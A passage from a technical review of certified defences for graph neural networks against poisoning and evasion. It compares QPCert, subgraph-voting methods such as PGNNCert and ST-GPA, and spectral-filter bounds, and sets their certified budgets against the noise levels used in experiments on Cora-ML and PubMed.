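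GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracies of the graph networks. Both use sums instead of averages, which Gosch and colleagues identify as the most important design difference. But differences between models can also reflect how loose each model's certificate is. A GCN without ReLU did especially well, possibly because its kernel bounds are tighter. For small δ, certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under a strong attack, but the gap widened as δ grew.

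Graph size seriously limits certification. On the two-class Cora-ML graph, certifying one node took from several seconds to a minute. On the full Cora-ML graph, which has seven classes, it took between a minute and ten hours, so the evaluation covered only 100 nodes. At those speeds, certifying all 2,925 unlabelled nodes would take between two days and more than three years. When the attacker could alter 5% of the unlabelled nodes in the full graph, only the GCN without ReLU did better than the network without links.

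QPCert also treats each test node separately, as if the attacker could poison the graph differently for each one. A real attacker must use one corrupted table for all of them, so accuracy under attack may be higher than certified accuracy. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves both problems for false labels, with a certificate that is exact and can cover the whole test set at once. Labels are easier to certify because flipping them leaves Q unchanged.

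### Splitting the graph and voting

PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), divides the links among 50 or 60 subgraphs, trains a separate network on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. A hash function, which turns a node's number into a fixed but random-looking value, assigns each link to a subgraph. A corruption that changes only a few subgraphs can change only a few votes, and showing this doesn't require analysing the training process.

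In the version designed for corrupted nodes, each link becomes two one-way links, and all the outgoing links of a node go into the same subgraph. The node can then influence other nodes in only that subgraph. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the second n₂, the prediction withstands

(n₁ − n₂)/2

changed networks, rounded down, with one vote subtracted first if a tie would go to the second class. With votes of 38 and 9, for example, 14 changed networks can at most reduce the lead to 24 against 23.

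Another version assigns whole links to subgraphs, so a corrupted node can affect as many subgraphs as it has links. Cora-ML papers have 5.6 links on average, so a budget of 25 affected subgraphs covers only about four papers with an average number of links.

On Cora-ML, the voting GCNs classified 68% of test papers correctly, compared with 73% for a single GCN. On PubMed, the voting GCNs classified 83% or 85% correctly, depending on the version, compared with 86% for a single GCN. Li and colleagues report that the method tolerates up to 25 changes on the node classification graphs. With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, the node version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% against 25 changes.

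The claim that PGNNCert's feature certificate covers any change to node features is too broad. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that every node is in every subgraph, so the certificate works only for classifying whole graphs. The features of a labelled node, and of the node being classified, enter the training of all 50 networks, so changing them can alter every vote.

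The proof appears to hold if all the corrupted nodes are unlabelled and the target is not among them. But Li and colleagues used 30% of nodes for training, so the chance that 25 randomly corrupted nodes are all unlabelled is about one in 7,500.

Splitting also leaves very few links in each subgraph. Cora-ML has 8,416 links, so each of 50 subgraphs gets about 168, and at least 89% of the papers in each subgraph have no links. The networks can still be fairly accurate because they keep all the words and labels, but they mostly classify each paper by its own words, which is a poor basis for resisting corrupted words.

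The 2026 study found the same weakness when it divided labels or links. Dividing the labels into 80 parts left each part with about ten labels for Cora-ML's seven classes, and the voting GCNs' accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for one GCN on the undivided graph. When the links were divided among more than about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a network that ignored links and so could not be affected by false ones.

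The study's remedy, ST-GPA, adds predicted labels and links to each part before the final training. This typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%, but the certified guarantee covers only false labels and links. The method also relies on clean features, because it hashes them to assign each label or link to a part.

Dividing the dictionary among the networks would more directly limit the effect of corrupted words. Each network would use a different set of words, so changing one word could affect only one vote, no matter how many papers the change appeared in. But with 50 sets, an average Cora paper would have only 0.36 words in each, so sparse features create the same difficulty as sparse labels and links.

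### Certificates for spectral filters

None of the model-specific certificates above covers UFG or QUFG. Zügner and Günnemann wrote theirs for GCNs, and Gosch and colleagues applied theirs to APPNP, GIN, GraphSAGE and the GCN with and without ReLU. Both certificates would need changes for framelets, because a framelet layer can give other nodes negative weights. Randomised smoothing and subgraph voting treat the network as a black box, so they could certify a vote of framelet networks without new theory.

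For a fixed filter followed by a linear classifier, an exact evasion certificate is easy to derive. If the attacker can change the whole feature table by a total size of e, the gap between classes a and b at node t can fall by at most

‖row t of g(L)‖ · ‖w_a − w_b‖ · e,

where g(L) is the filter, and w_a and w_b are the classes' weights. On the ring, the row has length 0.58 for one GCN step and 0.87 for a filter that deletes only frequency 2. With the same weights and the same gap, the GCN step therefore certifies changes 1.5 times as large. The sharper filter could make up for this only by producing a larger gap between the classes.

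UFG has a simple evasion bound as well. In the layer Φᵀ S(θ ⊙ ΦHW), splitting the features preserves the size of a change, and neither soft thresholding nor reconstruction can increase it. One layer therefore enlarges a change by at most

max|θ| · ‖W‖.

If c is the product of these factors over all layers and the gap is m, no feature change smaller than m/(√2 · c) can alter the prediction, apart from a correction for the small errors of the polynomial approximation. The bound is probably very loose, because it assumes that changing a distant paper's features can do as much harm as changing the target's own. It also does not apply to poisoning, which changes θ and W.

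### Certified budgets and experimental noise

The certified budgets are mostly much smaller than the noise in the experiments:

| Certificate | Budget | Noise in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | 1% of the entries per node, with a further limit on the total | Liu and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of all entries |
| Smoothing example | One added word in the whole graph | Flipping 5% of entries adds about 71 words to every Cora paper |
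| QPCert | δ of about 0.1 on 10% of unlabelled nodes | Guo and colleagues added noise of up to twice each feature's standard deviation |
| PGNNCert | 25 nodes, or 0.8% of Cora-ML, with the restrictions above | Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% to 50% of nodes |

QPCert comes closest. If each embedding has length one, as is normal for the language model that produced them, a typical entry is about 0.05. Adding Gaussian noise to 122 papers, a tenth of the unlabelled ones, involves about 47,000 random numbers, and the largest is usually a little over four standard deviations. Keeping all of them within 0.1 therefore requires a standard deviation of about 0.023, roughly half that of a typical feature. This is a moderate noise level, but it applies to only a tenth of the unlabelled papers.

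A defence can still work well at noise levels that no certificate covers, because random noise rarely resembles the worst case. For random noise, repeated trials are more informative than a certificate. If a prediction stays the same in 300 independent draws of the noise, the chance that another draw would change it is below 1%, with 95% confidence. In a poisoning test, each draw requires training a new network. Abbahaddou and colleagues measured a training time of 2.8 seconds for a GCN on Cora, so 300 draws would take 14 minutes.
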